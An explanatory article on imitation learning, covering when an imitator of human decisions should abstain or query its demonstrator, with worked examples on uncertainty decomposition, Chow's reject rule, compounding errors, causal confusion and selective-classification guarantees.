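# Imitating Human Decisions in New Contexts, and When an Imitator Should Abstain

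## Copying a person's decisions, and the choice to withhold an answer

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from records of what someone else did. It suits tasks that people can perform but cannot easily turn into written rules. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) lists ALVINN, a 1988 driving project at Carnegie Mellon University, among the early successes. ALVINN's neural network, which had a single hidden layer of five units, learned to turn camera images into driving actions and drove a vehicle across North America. Later systems learned helicopter aerobatics and knot tying from human experts, and AlphaGo, which beat a human master at Go, started by learning from records of human play.

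Every such program eventually encounters a situation that its records do not cover. It can act on whatever pattern it has learned, or it can hold back by stopping, doing something harmless, or asking what to do.

Suppose an office manager answers staff requests about leave, travel, equipment and refunds. A software assistant learns from three years of her replies and then answers in her place. The manager is the demonstrator, the person who supplies the actions to copy (some authors write "expert" or "mentor"), and the assistant is the imitator. The context is everything the manager can see when replying, including the request, the sender's history and earlier messages. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each context. The manager has a policy even if she has never put it into words, and the imitator's task is to match it. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully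 General Online Imitation Learning*, take the broadest view of context and let a policy depend on the whole history of events so far.

The simplest way to build the assistant is behaviour cloning, which means training a model to predict each recorded reply from its request. Osa and colleagues distinguish this from inverse reinforcement learning, which first infers the goals behind the behaviour and then chooses actions that serve those goals.

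Distribution shift is a difference between the contexts seen in training and those seen in use. For example, the company may open an office abroad, or a new tax rule may change what staff ask for. The assistant's own replies can also cause a shift, because one odd reply leads to follow-up messages that the manager never had to answer, and errors can grow over many steps. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a sales representative who emails clients, where nobody can restart a relationship with a real client after a mistake.

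### What the records leave open

More data of the same kind may not help with a new context. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda from the University of California, Berkeley, describes a hypothetical robot that learned to make coffee on a work surface holding only mugs and ingredients. When the robot is put to use, the surface also has a vase on it. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and the training data is consistent with all three. A million more demonstrations without a vase would not show which is correct.

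Plaut accepts that designers could add vases to the training data, but doubts that anyone can cover every situation in advance, particularly as new ones keep arising after training. Constant human supervision would solve this problem, but it becomes impractical as the number of machines grows, and a person may react too slowly to check each action. Plaut therefore proposes that the machine detect unfamiliar or uncertain situations and ask for help.

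Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, state the same difficulty formally. If the demonstrator reaches entirely different states in the new environment than in the old one, even unlimited records from the old environment do not determine how the demonstrator would act in the new one.

How much remains open also depends on what the learner assumes. The version space is the set of candidate policies that fit every recorded action, and the records settle a new case only if all of these candidates agree on it. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) give the example of a learner that must sort points on a plane by whether they fall inside an unknown rectangle. The data settle two of three new points if the rectangle's sides must be parallel to the axes, but none if the rectangle may tilt. What the coffee robot's records settle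 similarly depends on its assumptions. If the robot had also learned from a large body of human writing, that writing would give it evidence about vases, and the example would need a less familiar object.

### Two reasons for a 50/50 prediction

Suppose the assistant gives a 50% chance that the manager will approve a request to leave early on Friday. The records contain hundreds of such requests, and she approved about half, with no visible pattern. The assistant also gives a 50% chance that she will approve a request to attend a course overseas, but the records contain no such request. Two models fit the rest of the records equally well, and the 50% is the average of their predictions, which are 95% and 5%.

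The uncertainty about Fridays is aleatoric because it comes from variation in the demonstrator's own choices, and more data cannot remove it. More demonstrations could remove the uncertainty about the course, which is epistemic because it comes from a lack of data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare tossing a coin with guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may be equally unsure of both, but a dictionary can settle only the meaning of the word.

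Two standard formulas separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) gives one based on variance. If p is the probability of approval under one candidate model and p̄ is the average of p across models, the total variance p̄(1 − p̄) equals the average of p(1 − p) across models plus the variance of p between models. The first term is the aleatoric part and the second is the epistemic part. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives the corresponding split for entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits. The epistemic part is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual models' predictions.

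| | Early Friday | Overseas course |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of the two models | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.95 and 0.05 |
| Average prediction | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Aleatoric variance | 0.25 | 0.0475 |
| Epistemic variance | 0 | 0.2025 |
| Total entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Aleatoric entropy | 1 bit | 0.29 bits |
| Epistemic entropy | 0 | 0.71 bits |

A faithful imitator aims to act as the demonstrator would, with the same probabilities, so only the overseas course gives it a reason to ask. If the manager approves the course, the weight on the more generous model rises from 50% to 95%, and the predicted chance of approval for the next such request rises to about 90%. The manager's answer to a Friday request would be just one more sample from a distribution the assistant already has, so the assistant can approve half of these requests at random without asking.

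A demonstrator can vary decisions on purpose, so random approval is not necessarily a defect. Cohen and colleagues describe a travel agent who picks types of restaurant for demanding clients, many of whom want variety from night to night. She works by intuition and could not write down the probabilities she uses. Suppose a client wants vegetarian options two nights in three. An imitator that always chose the most likely option would provide them every night. In the example, clients leave once the pattern is clearly wrong, so this client would quit within about a dozen recommendations. Cohen and colleagues' imitator therefore queries only where its leading candidate models disagree.

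Plaut argues that even when uncertainty is irreducible, the system should defer the decision about a risky action to a supervisor, who may still choose to take the risk. The aim is to have a person decide whether to take the risk, even if the system learns nothing from the reply. This differs from the aim of copying a person's decisions faithfully.

The division between the two kinds of uncertainty is not as sharp as the table makes it look, because, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman stress, it depends on what the learner can observe. If the manager's Friday decisions follow a staffing rota that the records omit, they look random to the assistant, but adding the rota to the context would make them predictable. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, add that the disagreement term only estimates how much uncertainty further data would remove, and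 can be far off.

A single predicted probability cannot make this division. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) propose collecting two independent replies to each training input and teaching the model to predict the pair. If seeing one reply improves the model's prediction of the other, the model lacked knowledge. For the Friday request, the first reply does not change the prediction of the second. For the overseas course, a first approval raises the predicted chance of a second from 0.5 to 0.905. Their formula, 0.5 × (0.905 − 0.5), gives 0.2025, which equals the epistemic variance in the table. Independent replies are hard to collect in an office because a manager who has just answered a request will remember her answer.

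Current uncertainty scores for language models often mix the two sources, so they can indicate doubt when a question has several good answers. Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, tested 16 scoring methods on five models, including GPT-4.1. They compared questions with one correct answer to matched versions with several acceptable answers. On a scale where random rejection scores 0 and perfect rejection scores 1, the best method scored 0.64 on the single-answer questions and 0.39 on the others.

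### Ways to abstain, and what they cost

To abstain is to decline to act or answer. In practice this can mean four different things:

- Stopping ends the task. Goel and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car that learned on dry, sunny roads, meets a blizzard and pulls over. The cost is whatever the rest of the journey was worth, and stopping must itself be safe, which it is not in the fast lane of a motorway.
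- A fallback is an action that the designers already know to be safe, such as doing nothing or sending a bare acknowledgement. It keeps the system running but achieves little. It also teaches little, because the system does not find out what would have happened had it acted.
- A query asks the demonstrator to choose the action in the present context, after which the imitator carries on. It yields a new demonstration exactly where one was missing, at the price of an interruption and a delay.
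- Handing over for good gives the demonstrator control for the rest of the episode. Plaut favours this where stakes are high and uncertainty is substantial. It takes the most human time per request for help, including time on later steps that the imitator could have managed.

Plaut suggests that a machine can ask a person for help and use a fallback while it waits for a response. The timing of queries also matters. Cohen and colleagues cite robotics work in which people found consecutive queries more convenient than the same number spread over a long period. The imitator in that work asked more questions in total but interrupted less often.

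Coverage is the share of cases in which the imitator answers instead of abstaining. Accuracy figures should be reported with coverage, because an assistant that forwards every request to the manager makes no mistakes but has zero coverage and saves no work. An assistant that never abstains has full coverage, but it will eventually answer a request even though its records don't determine the answer.

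An imitator is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a calibrated assistant is right on 80% of the replies to which it attaches 80% confidence. An assistant can be calibrated without telling one request from another. If the manager approves 70% of all requests, an assistant that ignores their content and always predicts approval with 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Plaut describes a badly calibrated model whose confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones. It always states 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong, so withholding answers below a cut-off between those values would remove every mistake.

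### Chow's rule for a single prediction

How confident should the imitator be before it answers? Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for rejecting uncertain cases. Let a correct reply cost nothing, a wrong reply cost 1, and an abstention cost c. A reply with probability q of being right has an expected cost of 1 − q, so the cheapest reply is always the likeliest one. Call its probability p. Answering then costs 1 − p on average and abstaining costs c. The imitator should answer only when

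1 − p ≤ c, that is, when p ≥ 1 − c.

Because the rule picks the option with the lower expected loss for each request, it also minimises the expected total loss. If c = 0.1, the manager would accept ten interruptions to avoid one wrong reply, and the threshold is 0.9. When a request's top probability is 0.97, the expected loss from answering is 0.03, below the 0.1 from asking, so the assistant answers. At 0.80, the expected loss from answering is 0.20, twice the loss from asking, so it abstains.

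Suppose that in 100 requests the top probability is 0.98 for 60, 0.85 for 30 and 0.55 for 10. Answering them all gives an expected loss of 10.2, and abstaining on them all gives a loss of 10. Chow's rule answers the first 60 and abstains on the other 40, for an expected loss of 1.2 + 4 = 5.2 at 60% coverage, about half the loss of either alternative. If the loss from each interruption doubled to c = 0.2, the threshold would drop to 0.8 and coverage would rise to 90%.

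The cost c can be hard to specify. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes two alternatives: fixing the coverage and minimising the errors, or fixing a tolerable error level and maximising the coverage. The rule also doesn't need exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that at c = 0.2, top probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both are above the threshold.

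However, the rule makes a faithful imitator ask too often, because it counts a full error whenever the assistant's reply differs from the one the manager would have given that day. At c = 0.1, the assistant would forward every early-Friday request indefinitely, although it would learn nothing from the answers. An imitator that only has to match the manager's probabilities should instead apply its threshold to the disagreement between candidate models.

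A more serious weakness appears in new contexts, because the derivation assumes that p is the true probability of being right in the context where the decision is made. Suppose the assistant assigns its replies about the new foreign office a 0.97 probability of being right, but only 60% of them are. Under Chow's rule with c = 0.1, it answers. The expected loss is then 0.40 per reply, four times the loss from asking, and the rule includes no check that would reveal the error.

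*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection, which applies to cases unlike the training data. A threshold on the top probability catches novelty only if the model's confidence falls on unfamiliar cases, and it often does not. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two images that a neural network misread as a "typewriter keyboard" and a "stone wall", with 83% and 88% confidence. Both errors would pass the threshold at c = 0.2.

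Checking whether models disagree doesn't always solve the problem either. In a test by Johnson and colleagues, an ensemble (several models that learn from the same data) became confident and wrong in a region where the pattern was too fine for any of the models to fit. Ten copies of the coffee robot's model, all fitted to clear work surfaces, might likewise agree on a path through the vase. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that when the data can change without warning, assessing uncertainty becomes as hard as prediction. Even if the assistant's confidence were perfectly calibrated on last year's requests, the manager would have little reason to trust it on the first request from abroad.

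## How far copied behaviour carries over to new contexts

How well an imitator does if it never abstains depends partly on what happens after its first mistake.

### Errors that build on themselves

Suppose a car that copies a human driver steers slightly too far to the right. It now sees the road from an angle the driver never did, and the recorded driving contains no example of how to recover, so the next error is likely to be larger. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that such compounding errors can make losses grow with the square of the task's length.

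Let T be the horizon, which is the number of steps in one episode of acting, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the imitator's average error rate per step in the contexts that the demonstrator reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as

imitator's cost ≤ demonstrator's cost + T²ε.

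With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the last term is 100, the highest cost possible in a 100-step episode. An imitator that is right 99% of the time may therefore fail completely. This can happen because ε is an average over steps. An imitator that always gets the first step wrong, but would get the other 99 right on the demonstrator's path, has an error rate of exactly 1%. If that first mistake takes the car off the road for good, the imitator fails on all 100 steps.

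Mistakes do less damage in many tasks. Ross and colleagues quote an example in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. In training it is given the correct previous item, but in use it has only its own last prediction. At an error rate of 1%, their formula gives about 29 expected mistakes in 100 steps, compared with one if every prediction started from a correct item.

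Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the demonstrator's answers in the contexts that the imitator itself reaches:

1. Train an imitator on the demonstrator's records.
2. Let the imitator act, and note every context it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator which action is right in each of those contexts.
4. Add the answers to the records, retrain on everything, and repeat from step 2.

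After enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies satisfies

imitator's cost ≤ demonstrator's cost + uTε + a constant.

Here ε is the error rate of the best single policy on the contexts that the imitators reached during training. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over right after it. If the demonstrator can recover almost immediately, u is about 1, and the main term for ε = 0.01 and T = 100 falls from 100 to 1. On a cliff road where one wrong turn ruins the rest of the trip, u can be as large as T, and the term is 100 again.

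DAgger's basic form takes a lot of human time. The office manager would have to read the assistant's conversations and write down what she would have said at each point. Later methods reduce this work by having the expert respond only in selected contexts.

### When cloning alone avoids the penalty for length

The quadratic bound long served as an argument for querying. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that plain behaviour cloning can avoid the dependence on horizon if it trains with log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the imitator gave to the recorded action. A recorded action given a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the loss, while one given 1% adds 4.6.

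Regret is how much worse the imitator does than the demonstrator would have done. For a demonstrator who always takes the same action in the same context, Foster and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

with probability at least 1 − δ. R is the largest total reward in an episode, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and n is the number of recorded episodes. The horizon does not appear. For a task that either succeeds or fails (R = 1), with a million candidates and δ = 0.05, 1,400 recorded episodes keep the regret to about 0.1, whether an episode has ten steps or ten thousand.

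The proof counts the episodes in which the imitator and the demonstrator disagree, rather than the steps. Until they first disagree, they pass through the same contexts, so the chance that they disagree at some point is the same whichever of them is in control. The regret is at most R times that chance. In the 100-step example, an imitator that departs from the demonstrator in only 1% of episodes loses at most one step's worth of reward on average. The car that always errs at step one has an error rate of only 1% per step, even though it errs in every episode.

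The result assumes realizability, meaning that the demonstrator's true policy is among the candidates. The total reward must also stay bounded as episodes get longer. If each extra step can add reward, R grows with the horizon and regret grows in proportion to R. The policy must also share parameters across steps, as a single neural network does. With a separate rule for every step, the number of candidates grows so fast that the quadratic penalty can return. A demonstrator who varies her choices, like the manager on Fridays, is harder to copy. Regret then generally falls with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many records instead of twice as many.

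Under these conditions, Foster and colleagues prove that for some classes of policies, querying cannot improve on cloning. In other cases it can help. In one constructed task, a certain context would reveal which policy the demonstrator follows, but the demonstrator never enters that context, so the records don't contain this information. A learner that can explore and query the demonstrator identifies the policy almost at once.

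In the experiments, the imitator had the same network design as the demonstrator, so it could represent the demonstrator's policy exactly (realizability). Longer episodes did not noticeably increase regret for a simulated walking figure or in the Atari game BeamRider. Regret did rise with length in a bracket-closing task, where longer sequences require a more complex policy. These tests varied the task's length but not the environment, so they do not show how well cloning works in new contexts.

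Continuous actions cause a further difficulty, because an imitator's steering angle or joint position almost never matches the demonstrator's exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that these errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. For example, a one-millimetre deviation that grew by 10% per step would reach almost 14 metres after 100 steps. The result holds even when the physical system naturally damps disturbances and the demonstrator's policy is smooth and deterministic, provided the imitator's policy is also smooth and deterministic.

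Their proof uses two possible systems, each with its own demonstrator. Each demonstrator's policy keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the imitator cannot tell from the records which system it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would imitate either demonstrator poorly. In a simulation of such a hard case, sending no control signal eventually did better than every learned policy.

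Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways around the result. An imitator can commit to short sequences of actions, or use a diffusion model, which generates actions by gradually refining random noise. Plain cloning also works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. But if the system is unstable, no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations avoids exponential growth in the worst case. The walking figure of Foster and colleagues also had continuous actions but showed no such growth, so the growth described by the theorem occurs in hard cases but not in every robot.

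### When old and new contexts do not overlap

The guarantees so far assume that the imitator works in the same environment as the demonstrator. If the environments differ, the imitator can face the coffee robot's problem, where more data of the same kind does not help.

Imagine two managers who treat every domestic request identically, but one approves all requests from the new foreign office and the other refuses them all. Their domestic records follow the same distribution, so no learning method can use those records to tell which manager it is copying. Suppose an assistant trained on one manager's domestic records approves foreign requests with probability p. It would disagree with the generous manager on an expected share 1 − p of these requests and with the strict manager on a share p. One of these shares is at least a half, so over 100 foreign requests the assistant can expect at least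 50 errors with one of the two managers. A larger model would not reduce this minimum. Goel and colleagues conclude that a learner must abstain in unseen contexts to keep its regret low for every demonstrator who fits the records.

As with the coffee robot, outside knowledge can narrow the possibilities. If company rules exclude one of the two managers, the foreign replies are as reliable as those rules.

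New cases can come from the same distribution as the training cases. Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2020), in *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, proved guarantees for a robot handling new objects in this setting. They cloned 300 demonstrated grasps of mugs, then refined the policy by trial and error on 500 simulated mug placements. The theory guaranteed, with 99% confidence, an average success rate of at least 93.0% on new mugs, and the robot achieved 98.4% in simulation. Cloning alone had reached 83.3%.

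The same method was less reliable once the distribution changed. It guaranteed 88.8% success on an easy box-pushing task, but three runs on a real robot arm scored 80.0%, 86.7% and 93.3%. Ren and colleagues suspect that the shortfall came from differences between the simulator and the real camera and arm. Each run used only 15 boxes, so chance could also explain it.

### Copying a correlate instead of a cause

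Even where the contexts overlap, an imitator can learn to rely on the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose camera shows both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking from one moment to the next almost perfectly, so the imitator learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the car brakes, so this imitator does not start braking and drives worse than one that cannot see the dashboard.

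The office assistant could make the same mistake. Suppose the manager fills in a "cover arranged" field after she decides to approve someone's leave. The assistant can predict her past decisions perfectly from this field, but the field is always blank when a new request arrives, so the assistant refuses everyone.

*CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that learns to make coffee while the cup always stands beside a bowl. The robot may track the bowl instead of the cup, which causes no problems until someone moves the bowl.

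de Haan and colleagues produced the effect deliberately by adding the previous action to what the imitator could see in two control tasks and three Atari games. The added information either raised the number of demonstrations needed or prevented the imitator from reaching the demonstrator's level at all. In the game Pong, the imitator with the extra information predicted unseen recorded actions more accurately but scored lower when it played. They also reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained two driving policies in a realistic video game and gave one of them the car's recent positions.

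| | With recent positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision counts varied widely, but the policy that predicted the recordings less well drove better on all three measures. A test on held-out recordings therefore cannot rule out causal confusion, because the misleading correlation holds in those recordings too.

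Their remedy is to train one network that can act under any assumption about which inputs matter. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ such assumptions, or 1,024 for ten inputs. The method then finds the contexts where the resulting policies disagree most and asks the demonstrator what to do there. It needed far fewer queries than DAgger, because the answers only have to distinguish between a limited set of causal explanations. If no demonstrator is available, the method can try the policies out and compare their rewards.

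### Demonstrators who saw more than the imitator

Sometimes the true cause of an action is missing from the records. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of human drivers who understand hand gestures at a junction, which a self-driving car may be unable to recognise. Similarly, if the manager refuses trips after phone calls from the finance department, those calls are missing from the records, as the staffing rota was. The assistant can match how often she refuses, but its individual decisions will not reflect the budget.

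Hidden causes also help explain the brake-light problem. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the hazard on the road as a hidden cause of both the braking and the light. An imitator that cannot see the hazard has an even stronger reason to rely on the light.

An imitator can also draw the wrong conclusion from its own actions. In the manager's records, an approval is good evidence that she checked the budget. If the assistant approves a trip and then takes its own approval as evidence that the budget was checked, it may book the flights. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes how Ortega and colleagues use hidden causes to model this kind of error, called causal delusion.

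A better learning algorithm cannot recover a fact that no input reveals. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) discusses earlier work that derived a test for whether a learner can imitate a demonstrator who had different inputs. The test requires a diagram of what causes what, but in an office, nobody may have recorded which decisions depended on a phone call.

### Performance on unseen tasks

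Many standard benchmarks are poor tests of performance in new contexts, because their test episodes closely resemble the training episodes. Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025), in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, recorded one successful run of MountainCar, a simple control task, and replayed the same actions in 100 new episodes, without using any information about the context. The average score was −104.87, better than the −110 required to solve the task.

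The Labyrinth benchmark tests imitation methods on mazes whose layouts are absent from training. For the main test, researchers trained six methods on 100 mazes of 5 × 5 tiles and tested them on 100 new ones. The start and goal stayed in the same corners, and the imitator could see the whole maze. Success rates on the new mazes ranged from 0% to 5%.

Part of this failure came from too little training. Behaviour cloning had solved only 37% of its training mazes and 2% of the test mazes. With ten times as many passes through the data, it solved all the training mazes and 34% of the test mazes. With a stronger image network, it solved all the training mazes and 53% of the test mazes. The low headline scores therefore understate what cloning can do, but a large gap remains in a task that a simple search program solves every time.

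In the main test, DAgger scored 4% on new mazes, little better than cloning. It could query the correct action, but only in the training mazes. These queries help correct for situations that the imitator's own errors create, but they give no information about layouts it has not visited.

In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) kept the learning method the same but hid part of the task from the people giving demonstrations, who then had to explore to find a solution. The imitator trained on recordings that still contained the full view.

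In two maze video games, the blindfolded players saw only the area around their character. The researchers collected 4,000 successful demonstrations on 200 levels from players with each kind of view. Both imitators did about equally well on the training levels, but the one that copied blindfolded players did better on new levels. Blindfolded players took more steps, so the researchers tested whether the extra data explained the gain. They trained an imitator on 4,600 ordinary maze demonstrations, to match the total steps in 2,000 blindfolded ones. It still did poorly on new levels.

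The team also taught a robot arm to push pegs into holes of matching shape. The "blindfolded" demonstrators watched video in which software masked the hole. In another test, the researchers added visual noise instead of the mask. The table below gives success rates for imitators that learned from square and star pegs and then also attempted plus-shaped and elliptical ones.

| Demonstrator's view | Demonstrator | Square | Star | Plus (new) | Ellipse (new) |
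|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100% | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
| Noise up to 100 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
| Noise up to 170 | 95% | 92% | 71% | 58% | 62% |
| Noise up to 200 | 58% | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Hole masked | 100% | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |

Masking the hole raised success on the new shapes from about one in five attempts to nearly all of them. Heavy noise removed most of the benefit because the demonstrators often failed. Two new shapes are a narrow test, but the gap is large, and imitators of blindfolded demonstrators also did better across the ten shapes in the main experiment.

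However, the blindfold changes the behaviour to be copied. This is acceptable when the aim is to get a peg into a hole, since any successful method will do. But if the aim is to reproduce the manager's own decisions, hiding half of each request from her would produce a record of how she decides with half the information. The assistant might then generalise well, but from decisions she would not normally make.

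### More demonstrations or more variety

Zisselman and colleagues' theory separates the effect of more demonstrations per task from the effect of more tasks. One term in their bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations of each task. Another scales with √(I/m), where m is the number of tasks and I measures how much the demonstrator knows about the task at hand. More demonstrations of the same task reduce only the 1/n term. Once that term is small, improvement has to come from new tasks or a less informed demonstrator. Cutting I to a quarter reduces the √(I/m) term as much as demonstrating four times as many tasks. The peg experiments fit this pattern, since the blindfold helped most when the robot had trained on few shapes.

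Variety can also bring diminishing returns. In Ren and colleagues' box-pushing task, increasing the number of training boxes from 500 to 2,000 raised measured success on new boxes from 92.9% to 94.5% in the easy version and from 86.3% to 86.4% in the hard version. The guaranteed success rates rose more, from 86.1% to 90.4% in the easy version and from 75.4% to 81.0% in the hard version. The extra boxes mainly strengthened the guarantee, since the policy was already nearly as good with 500. The boxes were used for practice after cloning, not as demonstrations, so the figures are only indirect evidence about recording a wider range of human decisions.

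### When the demonstrator lies outside the candidate policies

Realizability often fails in practice. The imitator's model may be too small, it may ignore earlier events that the demonstrator remembers, or a robot's hand may be unable to move like a human hand. This failure, called misspecification, can bring back the penalty for long tasks.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures the difference between whole episodes of the imitator and the demonstrator with the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no overlap. Suppose the best candidate policy is at a distance of 0.001 from the demonstrator. In the worst case, training with log loss picks a different candidate, whose distance grows in proportion to the episode length. For episodes of about 1,000 steps,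 that distance can be of order 1, so the imitator's episodes no longer resemble the demonstrator's.

Training with log loss can select a poor candidate because log loss penalises very small probabilities heavily. A candidate that matches the manager in almost every conversation but gives zero probability to one reply she sent has an infinite loss, so training selects a different candidate, which may be mediocre everywhere.

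The records contain enough information to avoid this growth. Rohatgi and colleagues show that another estimator's error stays within a constant factor of the best candidate's at any horizon, but the estimator is too slow to be practical. In the worst case, any method that adds up a loss for each step, as language-model training does, has an error larger than the best achievable by a factor proportional to the horizon. For one simple class of sequence models, they prove under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can bring this factor close to a constant. When there are only two possible actions, extra computation can divide the factor by any fixed number, such as ten.

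An imitator with limited abilities must make some mistakes, and Espinosa-Dice and colleagues consider which ones it should make. Recordings of a skilled demonstrator seldom show what happens after a bad mistake, so the imitator has to act in the environment to find out which mistakes do the most harm. A common shortcut is to start practice from situations in the demonstrations, but a humanoid robot trained this way might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point without being able to get there. The researchers prove that practice should also start from situations that good policies within the imitator's abilities would reach, and results on simulated control and walking tasks supported this. The approach requires a place where the imitator can make mistakes safely, which an assistant that answers real staff may not have.

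## Proofs for a learner that is trained once and may stop

An imitator that may stop can do so instead of guessing which of the two managers it is copying. The proofs below concern a learner that trains once on fixed records, gets no further answers from the demonstrator, and must decide on its own when to stop.

### Answering only where every candidate agrees

Under the most cautious rule, the imitator answers only when every policy in the version space gives the same answer. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) analysed this rule for yes-or-no decisions by a demonstrator who always decides the same case the same way. If the demonstrator's true policy is among the candidates, it is also in the version space, so a unanimous answer must be correct, even in contexts unlike the recorded ones. With the two managers as candidates, the assistant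 would answer every domestic request and abstain on every foreign one.

No other rule with a zero-error guarantee can answer more often. If a rule answered a request on which two fitting candidates disagree, it would be wrong for at least one of the two possible demonstrators, because either candidate could be the true policy.

The cost of this caution is low coverage. For new cases from the same distribution as the m recorded ones, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

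coverage ≥ 1 − (0.69 × |F| + ln(1/δ)) / m,

where |F| is the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 recorded decisions and δ = 0.05, the rule answers at least 93% of new cases. With a million candidates, a guarantee of even 90% takes almost 7 million records. Ordinary learning, which never abstains, needs records only in proportion to the logarithm of |F|, so going from a thousand candidates to a million roughly doubles the requirement.

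In the worst case, no analysis can improve this bound by more than a constant factor. Suppose each candidate approves one type of request and refuses all others. A recorded refusal then rules out only one candidate, and the learner stays unsure about every type it has not seen.

Coverage can even be zero if there are infinitely many candidates. In one example, the candidates are all the straight lines that could separate two groups of points on a plane, and the points lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other. However many points the learner has seen, for any new point there is a line that fits all the earlier ones but puts the new one on the wrong side. This arrangement is unusually bad, but the rule has a useful coverage guarantee if the points come from a mixture of bell-shaped clusters.

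*Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) extended the approach to problems where no candidate is perfect. The learner aims to match the best candidate on the cases it answers. Under certain conditions, the region where it must abstain shrinks as records accumulate, but the exact method is hard to compute.

### Few refusals on old cases, few errors on new ones

The coverage guarantee applies only if new cases resemble the old ones. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) removes this condition with a framework called PQ learning. The learner gets labelled examples from a distribution P and unlabelled examples from a distribution Q. Q can differ from P in any way, as long as the correct answer to a given case is the same under both. In the office example, the learner would get domestic requests with the manager's replies (from P) and foreign requests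 without replies (from Q).

The learner outputs a classifier and a rule for which cases to reject. With probability at least 1 − δ, these must satisfy

share of P rejected + share of Q answered wrongly ≤ ε.

It may seem odd to limit rejections on P, when the learner will work on Q. But Q might consist entirely of cases that the records leave open, so no learner can promise to reject few of them. The limit on P rules out the trivial solution of rejecting everything. It also carries over to Q as far as the two distributions overlap:

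share of Q rejected ≤ share of P rejected + total variation distance between P and Q.

The total variation distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the learner rejects 5% of P and the distance is 0.2, it rejects at most 25% of Q. At a distance of 1, the formula gives no limit.

The unlabelled examples are essential. A spammer who finds one image that gets past a filter can send thousands of copies. Each copy looks ordinary on its own, but a dense cluster of copies in a region with no training examples is suspicious. A filter that fixes its rejection rule before seeing the new images cannot detect the cluster.

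Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Find another candidate that agrees with h on all the labelled examples but disagrees with it on many of the unlabelled ones.
3. Reject every case on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the remaining cases, until no such candidate disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the unlabelled examples.

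Each round rejects more than another share ε of the unlabelled examples, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. When the search ends, the examples that h gets wrong and Rejectron does not reject make up at most a share ε of all the unlabelled examples. If they made up more, step 2 could have continued the search by picking the true rule, which is a candidate and agrees with h on every labelled example. Rejectron never rejects a labelled example, and because its rejection rule depends on only a few candidates, it will rarely reject fresh cases from P either.

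Rejectron uses far fewer candidates than the unanimity rule, so it can answer more often, but it allows a small error rate. Halving that error rate takes about four times as many examples, compared with about twice as many in ordinary learning without a shift. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this fourfold increase in the worst case.

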